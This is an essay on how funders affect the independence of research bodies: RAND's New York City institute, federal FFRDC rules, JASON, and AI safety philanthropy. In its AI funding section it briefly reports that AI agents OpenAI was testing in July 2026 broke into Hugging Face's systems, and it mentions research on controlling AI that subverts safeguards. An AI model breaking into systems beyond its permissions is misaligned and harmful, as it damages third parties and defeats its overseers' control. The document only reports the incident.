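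RAND's most ambitious early civilian venture was in New York. In January 1968 it signed four contracts with the city to study its fire, police, housing and health services. Mayor John Lindsay, a reformer, wanted City Hall to have more control over the city's departments. At the press conference described in WNYC's *Mayor Lindsay Announces Partnership with Rand Corporation* (2000), he called RAND the "prototype of the think tank" but did not specify what it would work on. Rowen spoke of an "indefinite" commitment to the city.

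In July 1969 the partners set up a separate non-profit corporation, the New York City-RAND Institute, to do the work. Peter Szanton, the institute's president, describes the arrangements as novel in *Analysis and Urban Government* (1972). He had reason to think well of them, but they were unusual. Each agreement with a city agency had three parties: the institute, RAND and the city. The institute had its own board, but it existed mainly to serve one government and had no comparable client to fall back on.

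Its studies had a mixed record on the second test, whether they produced findings against the sponsor's interest. In housing, Ira Lowry and his colleagues reported in 1970 that rent control was holding many rents below the cost of keeping buildings in repair, and that owners were neglecting or abandoning them. This was unwelcome news for any elected mayor, because most New Yorkers were tenants. But it probably did not surprise the city housing officials who had asked for the research, and it gave them an argument for reform. Later that year the city adopted a system under which controlled rents could rise towards a calculated maximum.

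In health, researchers studied the city's nursing shortage and lead poisoning among its children. *Our History* says the lead study prompted the Health Department to step up its screening. That implies the department had been doing too little, which is mildly against the client's interest. But this is RAND's account of its own success, and a department can welcome a finding that helps it ask for a larger budget.

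A later RAND study of detectives shows how much a research institution's independence can depend on who its client is. The study found that nearly two-thirds of a broad group of serious reported crimes received less than half an hour of an investigator's attention. Detectives spent about 93% of their time on activities that did not lead directly to solving previously reported crimes, and most solved cases owed more to patrol officers, witnesses who could identify the offender, or routine procedure. Police departments had reason to dislike these findings, but they did not decide whether to renew the contract, because the US Justice Department paid for the work. RAND's New York researchers did not have that separation from the agencies they studied.

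### The fire-station models

The institute's most admired work and the most serious charge against it both concern the fire department. Alarms in New York had been rising steeply since the early 1960s, and the department first wanted help coping with them. By 1972 the city also wanted to save money, and the researchers' models offered a way to estimate what would happen if it closed or moved particular fire companies (a company is an engine or ladder truck with its crew).

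The basic idea is simple enough to write down. Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum, two of the institute's researchers, showed that the average distance D from a fire to the nearest free company in a district is roughly

D ≈ k√(A / (n − b)),

where A is the district's area, n is the number of companies based there, b is the average number already out on calls, and k is a constant that depends on the street layout and how the stations are spread. The institute's fuller models also took account of where stations were and how fast engines could travel.

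Suppose two districts of equal area have ten and four fire companies, and each has one company busy on average. Closing a company raises the average travel distance, D, by about 6% in the first district, where eight companies are left free instead of nine, and by about 22% in the second, where two are left free instead of three. An analyst who wants to increase travel distance as little as possible will therefore close a company in the district that has more of them. In New York, the districts with more companies tended to be old and crowded, and many were poor.

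The conclusion depends heavily on b. If seven of the first district's ten companies are out on a bad night, only three are free, and closing one raises D by 22% there as well. Averages over quiet and busy periods can hide this. The distance to the nearest company also doesn't show how long the second, third and fourth take to reach a large fire, or how much damage each extra minute does. The researchers used travel time partly because they could measure it, and good data connecting it to deaths and damage were scarce.

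Most of the fire stations the city closed in the 1970s were in relatively poor areas, such as the South Bronx and the Lower East Side. The urban epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace obtained the institute's fire reports in 1973 and have campaigned against the closures ever since. The introduction to *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017) says that the fires that swept the South Bronx "can in large part be blamed" on recommendations from the institute and the federal housing department, and calls the science behind those recommendations flimsy.

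In a 2010 book on the fires, the journalist Joe Flood argues that officials spared stations in politically influential neighbourhoods, and that the fire department's leadership pressed for new runs when it disliked a model's results. Only the second claim, if true, would mean that the sponsor influenced the research itself, since officials who ignored the models to protect a neighbourhood would have misused research that may have been honest.

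In the modellers' defence, their models estimated the consequences of closing a station, while elected officials and fire chiefs chose which ones to close. A city that had to cut its budget would have closed stations anyway, perhaps on worse grounds. Fires and the abandonment of buildings were also increasing well before the closures, which is why the department had sought help. This earlier increase seems the strongest objection to the Wallaces' broader claim. The closures may have made the fires worse, but showing that they caused a large part of them would take a careful comparison of similar neighbourhoods with and without closures.

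The reply is a weaker answer to the charge of political interference. The pattern of closures cannot settle it, because the formula would have favoured closures in districts with many stations even without interference. Comparing the closures that the models ranked as least harmful with those the city made could settle it. If wealthier districts appear only among the models' choices, politicians interfered after the modelling. Flood's account makes some interference plausible, but it relies partly on recollections from decades later.

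Sponsor influence is easier to see in the question the institute agreed to answer. The city wanted to know which fire companies it could lose with the least harm. A model of travel times is well suited to that question, but poorly suited to judging whether the city should be cutting fire protection at all in districts that were burning. Even with nothing falsified, the research was more useful to a mayor who needed savings than to the people living near the closed stations. An institute with a second client, such as a tenants' organisation or a federal health agency, might have been asked whether the cuts should happen at all.

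### How the institute closed

In practice, the institute's client was one side of the city's politics more than the city as a whole. Abraham Beame, who had lost the 1965 mayoral election to Lindsay, became the city's comptroller, its chief financial officer, in 1970. He challenged the mayor's use of outside consultants, including RAND, and the way the administration awarded their contracts. He returned to the subject repeatedly in press releases from 1970 to 1973, according to the finding aid at NYU Libraries. Because the comptroller could hold up payments, the institute was drawn into a dispute about mayoral power that had little to do with the quality of its research.

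Beame became mayor in 1974. In May 1975 the institute's board adopted a plan to dissolve it, and the managers petitioned for dissolution that August. The institute finished its last contracts in 1976, about eight years after Rowen's "indefinite" commitment.

Beame's hostility is one possible cause, but the city was also running out of money. LaGuardia and Wagner Archives' *Abraham D. Beame Collection* describes a fiscal crisis that nearly bankrupted New York and forced him to cut the workforce drastically, freeze wages and end free tuition at the city's university. A mayor in that position might have dropped even consultants he liked. The earlier quarrel probably made the institute easier to cut, but the timing alone doesn't show whether it would have survived under a friendlier mayor.

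The institute was dependent on the city because losing that one client could close it, whether the city ran out of money or withdrew in anger. The institute also had trouble collecting what it was owed. It delayed its dissolution to pursue a claim of at least $250,000 against the city, settled for $200,000, and passed the money to RAND, to which it owed about $400,000.

These sums were small for RAND. The institute's whole debt was less than 1% of RAND's revenue in 1976–77, and RAND had already set aside $320,000 in case the institute could not pay. RAND's accounts recorded the event that ended the institute in one line of a footnote.

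### The Pentagon Papers

RAND faced a much more dangerous sponsor in 1971. In 1967 McNamara had commissioned a secret history of American decision-making in Vietnam, later known as the Pentagon Papers. RAND held copies in Santa Monica, and Rowen allowed Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked on the history, to use them. From October 1969 Ellsberg secretly photocopied them with help from Anthony Russo, a former colleague who had co-written the Viet Cong morale study. The New York Times began publishing the papers in June 1971.

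The leak does not count as an unwelcome finding under the second test, because RAND neither published nor approved it. An open letter from October 1969 is better evidence. In it, six RAND analysts, including Ellsberg and Konrad Kellen, called for the United States to withdraw from Vietnam within a year. They wrote as individuals, and Rowen allowed it. Some colleagues were furious, partly because they feared RAND would lose contracts. RAND thus tolerated open dissent from its main sponsor's policy, but its staff still felt heavily dependent on that sponsor more than three years after the vote to diversify.

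After the leak, Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the Air Force to take custody of the classified documents at RAND. Other clients could not offset this threat, because a foundation or health department might replace a lost grant but could not supply access to military secrets. Having OSD as a second patron was also of limited help, since the secrets belonged to OSD and the Secretary could use the Air Force, RAND's oldest client, to act on his displeasure with RAND.

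Rowen lost the presidency as a result, and Donald Rice, from the White House budget office, succeeded him in 1972. RAND kept its Air Force contract. In 1977 its major sponsors included International Security Affairs, the OSD office that had overseen the secret history.

RAND's survival is the closest it has come to clearly passing the third test, since the displeasure was real and came from the top of the department. But RAND changed its leadership, so it did not survive entirely intact, and the Pentagon was angry about a security breach, which a contractor can promise to prevent in future without changing its research. How much the new civilian clients helped is also uncertain. They would have kept part of RAND alive if the Pentagon had cut it off, but the Pentagon may have held back mainly because it still wanted RAND's work, as the Air Force had in 1962.

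### RAND and the institute on the three tests

Diversification helped RAND most on the first test, if that test is whether it studied questions the Air Force would not have chosen. New clients widened the range of questions mainly by bringing their own. For example, the federal health department wanted to know the effects of different insurance plans, and it paid for RAND's health insurance experiment, which the Air Force had no reason to fund. The experiment enrolled 2,750 families and found that charging patients part of the cost reduced spending without harming most people's health, although some care worsened for the sickest and poorest.

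RAND still had little freedom to study questions that no client wanted answered. In 1976–77 it earned $1.6 million in contract fees and bought $1.5 million worth of property for future use, but it spent only $318,100 on its own research, under 1% of its revenue. Today RAND says that its topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", and that it uses gifts and its endowment for projects too new or too urgent to attract a client. In 2025 it drew $10.7 million from the investments its board controls, or about 2% of its spending. That is an improvement, but a larger fund of its own would probably give RAND more freedom to choose its questions than another client would.

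The evidence for an effect on the second test is weak. RAND published unwelcome findings both before and after it diversified. A 1977 report for the Advanced Research Projects Agency criticised how the Pentagon managed its people and estimated that better management could save $5 billion to $10 billion a year. It also concluded that the volunteer force, which the Pentagon had to defend in Congress, was working. RAND had given the Air Force a similar mixture of criticism and reassurance in the 1950s. The study of detectives suggests that unwelcome findings come more easily when the sponsor is not the organisation being studied, and a research institution can arrange that without having many sponsors.

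The number of clients plainly matters for the third test. In this period RAND never came near the year's reserve that Stanton had wanted. In October 1977 its working capital would have covered about nineteen days of its total costs, so its protection against losing the Air Force came almost entirely from its other contracts. (The accounts also list a $1 million Ford Foundation grant as part of its capital, which supports the view that Ford at some point gave RAND money and did not only lend it.) By 2025 RAND had available financial assets, including the investments its board controls, equal to about eight months of spending, so it would now have some time to adjust even if most federal agencies stopped paying at the same time.

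None of this protected the New York institute. RAND's trustees had authorised an endowment in 1974, partly to sustain its research on domestic social policy. But the fund held only about $314,000 in June 1975, when the city's money was running out, and RAND had not spent any of it by October 1977. A unit with one client gains little from its parent's other clients unless the parent can and will fund the unit's work when that client stops paying.

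## Do the rules for federally funded research centers protect independence?

RAND now does most of its Air Force work in Project AIR FORCE, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). An FFRDC is a privately run body with a long-term agreement to serve a US government agency. RAND runs similar centers for the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and much larger institutions such as Los Alamos National Laboratory are also FFRDCs. Federal rules require FFRDCs to operate with "objectivity and independence". The rules seem to protect the centers fairly well from companies that sell to the government, but they offer little protection from the agency that funds the work.

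### From the Bell Report to the current regulation

The rules date from the same months as RAND's conflict with the Air Force. On 30 April 1962 President Kennedy received the Bell Report, a review of government contracting for research led by David Bell, the director of the Bureau of the Budget. Robert McNamara was among the review's members. By then, nearly 80% of federal spending on research and development went to work done by outside organisations. The Bell Report warned that some contractors were advising the government on purchases from which they might profit, and that the government was losing the expertise to judge their advice.

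Bell wanted officials to keep control of the main decisions, and wanted better pay for government scientists so that agencies could supervise contractors competently. He also saw a place for non-profit organisations, because they could be independent of both the government and the market. But the report mainly addressed self-interested contractors and weak supervision, and offered much less help to an adviser whose government client disliked the advice.

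For two decades agencies largely made their own arrangements, until the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, a White House office, set common rules in Policy Letter 84-1 in April 1984. The government added them to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), its general rulebook for purchasing, in February 1990, according to the notes in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001). The main policy is in section 35.017.

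### What the rules require

Each center has a written sponsoring agreement that states its mission and lasts at most five years, though the agency can renew it repeatedly. *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* encourages long relationships because continuity attracts good staff. It also states that they should help a center maintain its objectivity. This is plausible because a consultancy that must win a new contract every few months has a constant reason to please its client, whereas a center with four years left on its agreement risks less by disagreeing with its sponsor. However, the agreement doesn't guarantee a volume of work. The sponsor has to keep its support reasonably steady only as far as this suits its needs, so it can shrink a center it dislikes without ending the agreement.

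Unlike ordinary contractors, centers also have access to government staff, facilities, and sensitive data, including suppliers' commercial secrets. An analyst comparing two manufacturers' missiles, for example, may need confidential cost figures from both. Neither manufacturer would want to give those figures to a potential competitor, so a center may not use its access to compete with private companies, or bid against them for federal contracts other than contracts to operate a center. This arrangement is sensible, but it makes the center more dependent on its sponsor, since no other funder could supply the data.

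The sponsoring agreement must also specify whether the center may work for anyone else, for whom, and by what procedure. The center may do outside work only when the private sector can't. These limits apply only to the center, so its parent organisation can still take other clients. RAND can accept a foundation's grant outside its defence centers, even if the Army would not want its own center to do the work.

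A center must be free of organisational conflicts of interest. Case law has developed three categories, which *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a guide by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists as unequal access to information, biased ground rules and impaired objectivity. A firm has unequal access if its government work gives it inside knowledge that rival bidders lack, and it biases the ground rules if it helps write the specifications for a contract that it then tries to win. Its objectivity is impaired if, for example, it has to evaluate its own products. All three categories concern a contractor's other work and ties. A center's wish to keep its sponsor happy could bias its advice just as much, but it doesn't fit easily into any of them.

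The Pentagon has an additional rule for its own centers, which dates from the 1992 budget and appears in *235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. It may not fund a center if one of the center's trustees also sits on the board of a company with a defence contract, unless the Pentagon has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy. In effect, the rule makes centers adopt a policy but does not itself keep contractors' directors off their boards.

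Before renewing an agreement, the sponsor must comprehensively review whether it still needs the work, whether another organisation could do it, whether the center is well managed, and how well the center serves its needs. This last assessment covers the center's objectivity and independence, along with its speed of response and its familiarity with the sponsor's needs. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to renew. An agency can therefore mark a center down either for lacking independence or for failing to understand what the agency wants, and a center that has just delivered an unwelcome report may find it hard to tell which of these its sponsor has in mind.

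Federally funded research centers have two modest protections against a displeased sponsor. An agency that gives up a center must tell the center's other government users and let them take over the sponsorship. And since 1986, the Defense Department has had to report to Congress and wait 60 days before creating a new center. This probably gives existing centers a little bargaining power, because an angry sponsor can't immediately replace them with new ones.

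For the most part, though, the rules bind the center to its sponsor. They resemble Zuckert's 1961 policy for RAND, which Collbohm refused.

| Subject | Zuckert's policy, 1961 | Current rules for centers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside work | Coordinate with the Air Force before accepting it | The sponsoring agreement settles whether the center may accept it, and how |
| Business affairs | Open to Air Force scrutiny | Full disclosure to the sponsor |
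| Fees above costs | The Air Force limits them | The sponsor decides whether a fee is appropriate |
| Assets on closure | The Secretary of the Air Force directs what happens to them | The agreement settles who owns them |

The current rules are milder on the last point. They require an agreement on assets but don't assign them to the government. They also require a plan for any reserves. A sponsor could agree to let a center save a year's running costs, as Frank Stanton wanted RAND to do, but it would have to accept a plan meant mainly to help the center survive without the sponsor.

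The arrangement was not necessarily a mistake. The government wanted advisers who could see its secrets and had nothing to sell, and such advisers are about as independent as an adviser can be when the choice is between two companies' aircraft. They are much less independent when the question is whether the agency that funds them should buy any aircraft, or whether its plans were sound.

### What the 2025–26 rewrite changed

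In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to simplify the whole FAR. That July, the council that writes the regulation posted interim text for the part on research contracts (*New Model Deviation Text Posted*, 2025). *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that nearly all federal agencies have adopted the interim texts. The council proposed a permanent version on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October, but did not say when a final rule would take effect.

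The interim text, set out in *FAR Overhaul*, moves the rules for centers into a subpart of their own and keeps nearly all of their substance. The line-by-line comparison in Schwabe's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), from another law firm, shows a few changes that might matter:

- The old text described it as "not the Government's intent" that centers use their privileged access to compete with companies. The new text forbids it.
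- The old list of possible outside clients included profit-making organisations, and the new list leaves them out. Since the list only gives examples, this doesn't clearly ban such work.
- The old text let an outside organisation's work go ahead only if the sponsor took responsibility for its fitting the center's mission. The new text drops that duty but still requires all work to fit.

The first two changes slightly strengthen protection against commercial interests. None of the three affects a sponsor's power over its own center, and the review criteria are unchanged.

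A proposal elsewhere in the FAR could eventually have a larger effect. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* explains that any section not required by statute would expire after four years unless the council renewed it. Even then, the section would stay in the FAR until the council formally removed it. In the interim text, the only rule for centers that cites a statute as its basis is the limit on creating new ones. The duty to work with objectivity and independence began as White House policy, so it would apparently need renewing. The council's drafters have just kept that duty, and the council has shown no sign of wanting to drop it. But the council would have to renew it every few years, and the centers' sponsors would be among the agencies with a say.

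### Sponsors grade their own centers

Auditors have repeatedly criticised how agencies oversee their centers, though mostly over cost and competition. In 1992 a Senate subcommittee under Carl Levin published a report titled *Inadequate Federal Oversight of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's adviser on science, wrote a history of the Pentagon's centers that traced disputes over their cost, control and exemption from competition back to the 1960s.

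In *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recounted a finding by the Pentagon's inspector general. The inspector general had found that the centers' mission statements did not identify what only they could do, so sponsors were giving them work without adequately considering who else might do it. The five-year reviews are supposed to include a search for alternatives, but if a center's mission is broad enough to cover almost any defence study, its sponsor can always conclude that it still needs the center.

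In *Federal Research* (2008), GAO examined centers in four departments. The government spent $13 billion on 38 centers in 2006. Three of the departments generally opened their contracts to competition, while the Defense Department consistently awarded its contracts without it, as the law allows. Agencies approved the centers' research plans or individual projects and evaluated their performance, often every year. So a center's freedom to choose its questions depends a good deal on how its sponsor uses this power of approval.

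Weak reviews may not harm independence. A center whose renewal is nearly automatic has less to fear from an unwelcome report than one that must justify itself from scratch every five years, and more competition could make centers more eager to please. But a routine renewal is no evidence that a center has been independent. The sponsor benefits from the center's work and decides what that work will be, so its judgment of the center's objectivity isn't very reliable. A better review would have outsiders compare a sample of reports with what the sponsor had hoped to hear. GAO's audits focused on management and did not attempt this comparison.

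### The F-22 study

A difficult case tested the rule on trustees in 2006. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs centers for the Pentagon and other agencies, had studied whether to buy 60 F-22 fighters under one three-year contract instead of a new contract each year. It estimated that the three-year contract would save about $225 million. The Air Force wanted that contract, and senators who supported it cited the study when they won a vote for it in June.

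IDA's president, the retired admiral Dennis Blair, was also a director of EDO Corporation, which supplied missile launchers for the F-22. In July the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, drew attention to the connection. Blair told the Washington Post that his link to EDO was not large enough to require him to recuse himself. Later that year, the Pentagon's inspector general found that Blair had violated IDA's conflict-of-interest standards by failing to disqualify himself, but that he had not influenced the outcome of the study. Blair left IDA in 2006.

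The rules are meant to catch this kind of tie, and they partly worked. IDA had a policy that called for recusal, but the head of the organisation had to apply it to his own case, and he got it wrong. An outside group then exposed the problem, and an inspector general who did not answer to IDA settled it. The Pentagon could have avoided this by banning its centers' leaders from contractors' boards, with no exception for approved policies. The centers would lose some experienced people, but that seems a small loss when the job is a full-time presidency.

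The inspector general's finding about influence is only partly reassuring. He could establish whether Blair had tried to change the analysis, but it would have been much harder to establish whether IDA's staff had favored a conclusion that their client would welcome, and the conflict-of-interest rules gave nobody a reason to check. GAO, which does not depend on Pentagon contracts, argued at the time that the purchase failed to meet the usual conditions for a multiyear contract. That doesn't show that IDA was biased, because GAO was answering a partly different question. Still, IDA's reliance on the Pentagon as a client may have mattered more than Blair's seat on EDO's board, which got most of the attention.

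### The withheld study of Iraq planning

The Arroyo Center, RAND's center for the Army, finished a study of planning for postwar Iraq in the summer of 2005 and prepared an unclassified version for publication. The Army did not release it. Michael Gordon reported this in the New York Times in February 2008, under the headline "Army Buried Study Faulting Iraq Planning".

The study criticised nearly everyone involved in the planning. By Gordon's account, it faulted President George W. Bush for not resolving disputes between departments, and the Defense Department for taking charge of reconstruction without the capacity to plan it. It also found that General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, had misunderstood what his forces would need to do afterwards. The Army explained that the researchers had taken a broader view than it had wanted or authorised. Gordon also reported that some officials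 had worried about the Army's relations with Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense until late 2006.

This is strong evidence that RAND studied what its sponsor would not have chosen, because the Army itself complained that RAND had gone beyond the subject. RAND also put in writing unwelcome findings about people far more powerful than its client. But it did not publish them over the Army's objection, and the public could not read them for almost three years. RAND released the study as *After Saddam* in mid-2008, a few months after Gordon's article. The timing suggests that the publicity helped, although Rumsfeld's departure had also removed one reason for holding the study back.

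The Army broke no obvious rule for research centers. Those rules require a center to disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor but give it no right to disclose its findings to anyone else. Under the broader part of the FAR on research contracts, agencies "should" share results with other agencies and the private sector, subject to their own policies on security and data. This is advice to the sponsor that a center can't enforce.

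A sponsoring agreement could narrow this gap without giving up secrecy by letting the center publish any unclassified report after a fixed period, say 90 days, unless the sponsor identified specific passages that would damage security. The sponsor could publish its disagreement alongside the report. An agency might then commission fewer studies that might embarrass it, or ask for more of them as private briefings. But it would have to decide before it knew the findings, which is considerably better than deciding afterwards.

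RAND kept the Army's center, but this is only weak evidence that it could survive a sponsor's displeasure, because the Army never seems to have threatened the contract and RAND had largely done what the Army wanted.

### JASON, which lost its sponsor twice

JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly university professors, that has advised the US government since 1960. Its members hold security clearances and spend part of each summer working on technical problems for defence, intelligence and other agencies. The group is not an FFRDC, but it works through a contract with MITRE, a non-profit that runs several of them. Most unusually, the existing members choose the new ones.

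In 2002 JASON lost its main sponsor, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), because it refused to admit three people whom DARPA had picked. DARPA argued that JASON had too many physicists and had not adapted since the Cold War, which was a reasonable concern for a client. But JASON was right to defend its control over its membership, because a sponsor that chooses its advisers can shape their advice without interfering in a study, as the drug companies did when they funded Joel Morganroth and dropped Robert Winkle. Later that year the Pentagon's research and engineering office, to which DARPA reported, took over the sponsorship.

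That office's successor also withdrew, telling MITRE in March 2019 that it would not renew the contract and saying its needs had changed. Other agencies used the same contract to commission studies, so its end threatened their work too. Representative Jim Cooper made the decision public at a House hearing in April. Within weeks the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, announced a temporary contract of its own. In the defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress then directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON.

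The NNSA had reason to know that JASON's advice could be inconvenient. In 2006 the group reviewed research on the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons and concluded that most types would last at least 100 years, which weakened the case for a large new factory to replace them. In November 2019, while the NNSA was supporting it, JASON urged the agency to restart production of the cores as soon as it could. JASON may have been grateful for the support, or it may have changed its advice because circumstances had changed, since the country had gone many years without a proper production line. The same letter also criticised the NNSA for doing too little research on how plutonium ages, which makes gratitude a less likely explanation.

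JASON survived both times because other parts of the government wanted its work and could pay for it. In 2019 it also had supporters in Congress. The FAR requires an agency that gives up a center to offer it to the center's other users. JASON's rescue shows how much this can help when a center has other users, which the New York City-RAND Institute did not.

JASON was willing to refuse DARPA before it knew that another sponsor would step in because its members had university salaries. If the group had closed, they would have lost some interesting work and a modest daily fee, whereas a full-time analyst at RAND or IDA would have lost a job. JASON also had no large permanent staff or laboratories to pay for while it looked for a new sponsor. It withstood its sponsor's displeasure better than RAND did in 1962, because it kept control of its membership even though DARPA actually left.

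Professors working part-time, as JASON's members do, could not have run a study as large as RAND's health insurance experiment. JASON also relies on the government for clearances and classified data, and every rescue has come from within the federal government. A president who wanted to silence it could probably do so, even if its members had other income.

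## Who pays for AI safety research, and has the money shown influence?

JASON could refuse its sponsor because its members had university salaries. Much AI safety research takes place at small non-profits whose staff have no such second income. Most of these non-profits' philanthropic money has come from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it recommends grants for their foundation, Good Ventures, to make. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, also pay for safety research, much of it done by their own employees.

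Funders have clearly affected which AI safety work gets done, and in one case a company's funding also delayed disclosure of the company's role. There is much less evidence that funders have changed what researchers find.

### The main funders

These are rough figures for six large philanthropic funders, counting only their AI safety grants:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Link to a frontier AI company |
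|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Varies with the donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns 26% of OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Its funder, Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
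| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Its co-founder, Eric Schmidt, invested in Anthropic in 2021 |

The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving leaves out any grants it did not publish. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, and its 2026 figure is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain, because the foundation plans to give away $1 billion this year across all its causes, and its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety.

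On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about three-quarters of the six funders' money in 2025 and will supply a little under three-fifths in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) is broadly consistent with this. It describes funding from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding. It also estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion a year, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety. The six funders gave about $535 million in 2025.

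Few people decide where this money goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, wrote that there are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. If they share an outlook, researchers who don't share it may struggle to get funding even when there are several funders.

### What the Anthropic listing changed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three ways in which its shares could become charitable money:

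- The company put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
- Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and the company's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion. Both are TechCrunch's estimates at $95 a share.
- The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

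So far the listing has changed expectations more than grants. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and the founders may have to wait a year. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

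Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety researchers outside the company. Anthropic says its own safety research will continue in-house and that the Public Benefit Fund is for other kinds of giving (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Its employees are a likelier source. If 1% of their pledges and the matching gifts went to AI safety, that would be about $760 million, more than the six funders gave in 2025.

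A much larger figure, roughly $40 billion a year in new American giving, has circulated for AI wealth as a whole. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, cited it in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He was restating a calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets and assumed that donors would spend 10% of it each year. American private foundations generally have to pay out only about 5%, which would put the total under $20 billion. Ransohoff's projection would add about 6% to the $617 billion that Americans gave in 2025, but it covers every cause and doesn't show how much would go to AI safety.

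In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Her main example is Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to subvert their safeguards. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Berger told Smith that Redwood's kind of work "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

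Stan's argument applies more to the likely future than to the present, because most of the money Coefficient Giving has given away came from Facebook wealth. But if Anthropic's employees become the main donors, a fall in its share price would shrink the budgets of the researchers who assess it. A report damaging enough to lower the share price could then reduce future funding for the researchers who wrote it, even if no donor objected to it.

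### Shared investments

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The other investors included Moskovitz, Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures. Four of the six funders in the table therefore have ties to that round. If a researcher lost Coefficient Giving's support for criticizing Anthropic, they could apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but its donor, Tallinn, also invested in Anthropic.

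Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025. When Smith brought up the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied that it was "definitely not" and that it tried to be collegial with both companies.

Moskovitz and Tuna, donors to Coefficient Giving, transferred their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson whom Pollard cites. They have not named the non-profit. If it funds their philanthropy, their grants could still grow with Anthropic's share price.

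As a second step, Coefficient Giving adopted a policy in October 2026 of giving a malaria charity any shares it receives when it invests in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the policy is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent. This is a stronger measure than disclosure because the funder no longer benefits if the company prospers. However, the policy applies to future shares and seems not to affect the couple's older Anthropic holding.

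### FrontierMath

The best-documented case of a company's money affecting AI research involves a mathematics test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a set of difficult original problems commissioned from more than 60 mathematicians. Models at the time solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

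OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them, and had access to most of the answers. Many of the mathematicians had not known this when they wrote the problems. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained publicly, and Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

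This is documented influence, because the sponsor's terms determined what Epoch could tell its contributors and readers when that information mattered for judging the sponsor's own product. It isn't evidence that o3's score was false. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score was legitimate but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

Epoch held back a set of problems whose answers OpenAI did not have, so that it could check whether a model had been trained on the test. In April 2025 it tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own figure. Epoch gave innocent explanations for the difference: OpenAI had released a different version of the model and probably used more computing power for its own test, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. Even so, publishing the lower score counts as at least a modest pass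 on the second test, whether a body publishes findings against its sponsor's interest.

Epoch also received grants from Open Philanthropy, so it probably did not depend on OpenAI to survive. It accepted the secrecy anyway, perhaps because it wanted to build the benchmark and OpenAI was willing to pay for it. A research body with another large funder can therefore still accept harmful terms from the sponsor of a particular project. After the dispute, Epoch stated publicly who owned the problems and which answers OpenAI could see, but this disclosure did not end OpenAI's privileged access.

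### What Good Ventures declined to fund

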